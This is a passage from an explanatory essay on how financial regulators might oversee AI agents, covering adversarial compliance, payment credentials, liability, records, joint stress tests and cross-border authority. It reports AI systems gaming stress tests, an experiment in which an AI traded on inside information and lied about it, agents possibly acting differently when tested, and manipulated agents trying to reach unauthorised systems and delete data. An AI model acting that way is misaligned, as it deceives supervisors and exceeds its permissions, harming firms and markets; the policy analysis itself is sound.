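Danielsson objects that regulators may lose control even inside one country. The capital and liquidity rules for banks are public and change slowly, so an AI system can readily search for the most profitable way to comply with them. It might find a form of borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing, or arrange a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing its real risk. Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance" because it can be entirely legal. Meanwhile, supervisors still rely on reports, inspections and conversations.

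Suppose one in a thousand dangerous portfolios happens to pass a particular stress test. A team that tries 50 has about a 5% chance of finding one, while a program that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. The supervisor can respond by choosing the test after the firm has fixed its portfolio, but then honest firms can't plan for the test either.

Supervisors also have less direct influence on risk-taking than before, because they oversee the firm, which must then control its own AI. Danielsson cites an experiment in which an AI system was told to obey securities law and make profits, but traded on inside information and then lied about it. Threats of prison or a lost bonus don't affect such a system, but they do affect the managers who can retrain it or switch it off. Supervising the firm therefore still matters, provided the managers can tell what their system is doing.

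Supervisors could use AI themselves, and they have data on many firms that no single firm can see. But Danielsson warns that if they buy the same models as the banks, they may share the banks' blind spots and mistake agreement with the banks for evidence that both are right. His argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of this gaming already happens.

### Proof of whom an agent acts for

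Markets depend on legal arrangements that economists usually take for granted. A seller can identify a buyer, hold them to a contract and sue them if they don't pay. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the economist Andrew Koh ask what would make this possible when AI agents plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight.

A woman who sends her AI agent to book a week by the sea could get a digital credential for it from her bank. The credential would name her, allow hotel payments of up to £800 and expire at the end of August. The agent would sign each payment with a secret key, and the hotel could check the signature and ask the bank whether she had cancelled the credential. Google published a similar scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Breeden warned in June 2026 that AI firms and payment systems are developing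 their own protocols, which could leave agents confined to separate networks. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the infrastructure still missing.

A credential proves authority, not good judgement. If a fake hotel page tricks the agent, the signature on the payment is still valid.

### Liability for errors

Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell had earlier compared instructions to an AI system with contracts, since neither can cover every situation. The woman may forget to say that the hotel must not be a building site. A human travel agent would know this anyway, but if software doesn't, somebody has to pay for the mistake.

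Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of making a £1,000 mistake. Better testing would cost its developer £2 per user and prevent four fifths of the mistakes, saving £8 on average. If users bear all the losses and can't tell careful developers from careless ones, the developer has little reason to spend the £2. If the developer has to cover the losses, it saves money by testing. But a user who never pays has less reason to set a sensible spending limit, so it may be best for the user to bear the first £50 of each loss.

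Liability works less well for failures that affect many users at once. If a bad update costs 100,000 users £1,000 each, they are owed £100 million, and a developer with £5 million goes bankrupt. The law could require insurance, but the insurer would face all the claims at the same time. Liability rules can make ordinary errors rarer, but large shared failures also require capital or a public backstop.

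### Records, joint tests and authority across borders

Supervisors would need records of each agent's instructions, its model version, the data it received, the orders it sent and any human approval. An agent's explanation of its orders would not be enough. Danielsson points out that private AI systems already generate the reports that supervisors read. The records would also need a common format so that supervisors could combine them across firms, which nobody could do for Archegos.

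Stress tests have to cover firms together for a similar reason. Suppose each of twenty firms' agents would sell £1 billion of government bonds after a bad shock, and the market can absorb £5 billion. Each firm would pass a separate test, but together they would sell four times what the market can absorb. In an exercise in 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 financial firms how they would respond to a shock, showed them the combined effect and asked again. Breeden wants to develop such simulations for agents. These could run the software itself instead of asking managers to predict what it would do, though an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. Breeden also suggests exploring whether agents' goals could include public aims such as stability.

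Institutions for exercising authority across borders are the least developed. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A firm's controls over its own agents don't reach the other two settings. An agent might have a Brazilian owner, an American model and a British bank account, and trade on an exchange in Frankfurt. American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded from west London, almost five years after the flash crash. Although punishment can wait that long, a faulty agent must be stopped quickly, so countries would have to agree beforehand who may suspend its credentials.

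### Rules and proposals in late 2026

| What agents need | In force | Voluntary, planned or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of whom they act for | Banks must identify their customers, but not by a common standard for customers' agents | Private payment protocols |
| Liability for errors | General refund rules for unauthorised payments | A UK Treasury consultation on agent payments |
| Readable records | British and EU trading firms must record which algorithm sent an order | International guidance on documenting AI use |
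| Joint stress tests | Tests of banks and markets, not designed for agents | Simulations with AI agents, such as Project Logos |
| Authority across borders | Cooperation between national supervisors; standing swap lines between six central banks | Guidance and information-sharing on AI |

In Britain, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. It is unclear whether this rule applies when the customer authorised an agent and the agent bought the wrong thing. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers accountability, liability and compensation for agents' transactions unresolved.

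In her June speech, Breeden said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that it is probably unrealistic to have a human approve everything they do, but she announced no new rules for agents. At the time, the Treasury intended to consult on how payment regulation should adapt. The Bank of England is also leading work with private firms to design new infrastructure for everyday payments that can support agents. A consultation on that opened on 25 June.

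The Bank of England has rejected the charge that it is waiting to see what happens. It told Parliament in April that it was running scenarios and simulations of AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Regulators can use that work to learn which rules they need, but it doesn't bind any firm.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, provides international guidance. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve voluntary practices that the FSB published on 15 October, including clear responsibility, testing, human oversight in proportion to an agent's autonomy, and plans for the failure of outside AI suppliers. One case study shows why a firm might adopt them. In tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into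 trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a large bank whose AI agent watches for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. Human analysts approve each rule before use. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. Human approval is practical here because analysts check a rule once, and the rule then applies to millions of payments. The draft also warns against assuming that human involvement guarantees effective oversight.

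These practices mostly concern what happens inside one firm. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB said at the consultation stage that it had not developed them to address risks from the most advanced AI models, though some would help. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 countries in August that those risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The FSB's decisions are not binding, so any power to stop an agent in another country would have to come from national laws or a treaty.
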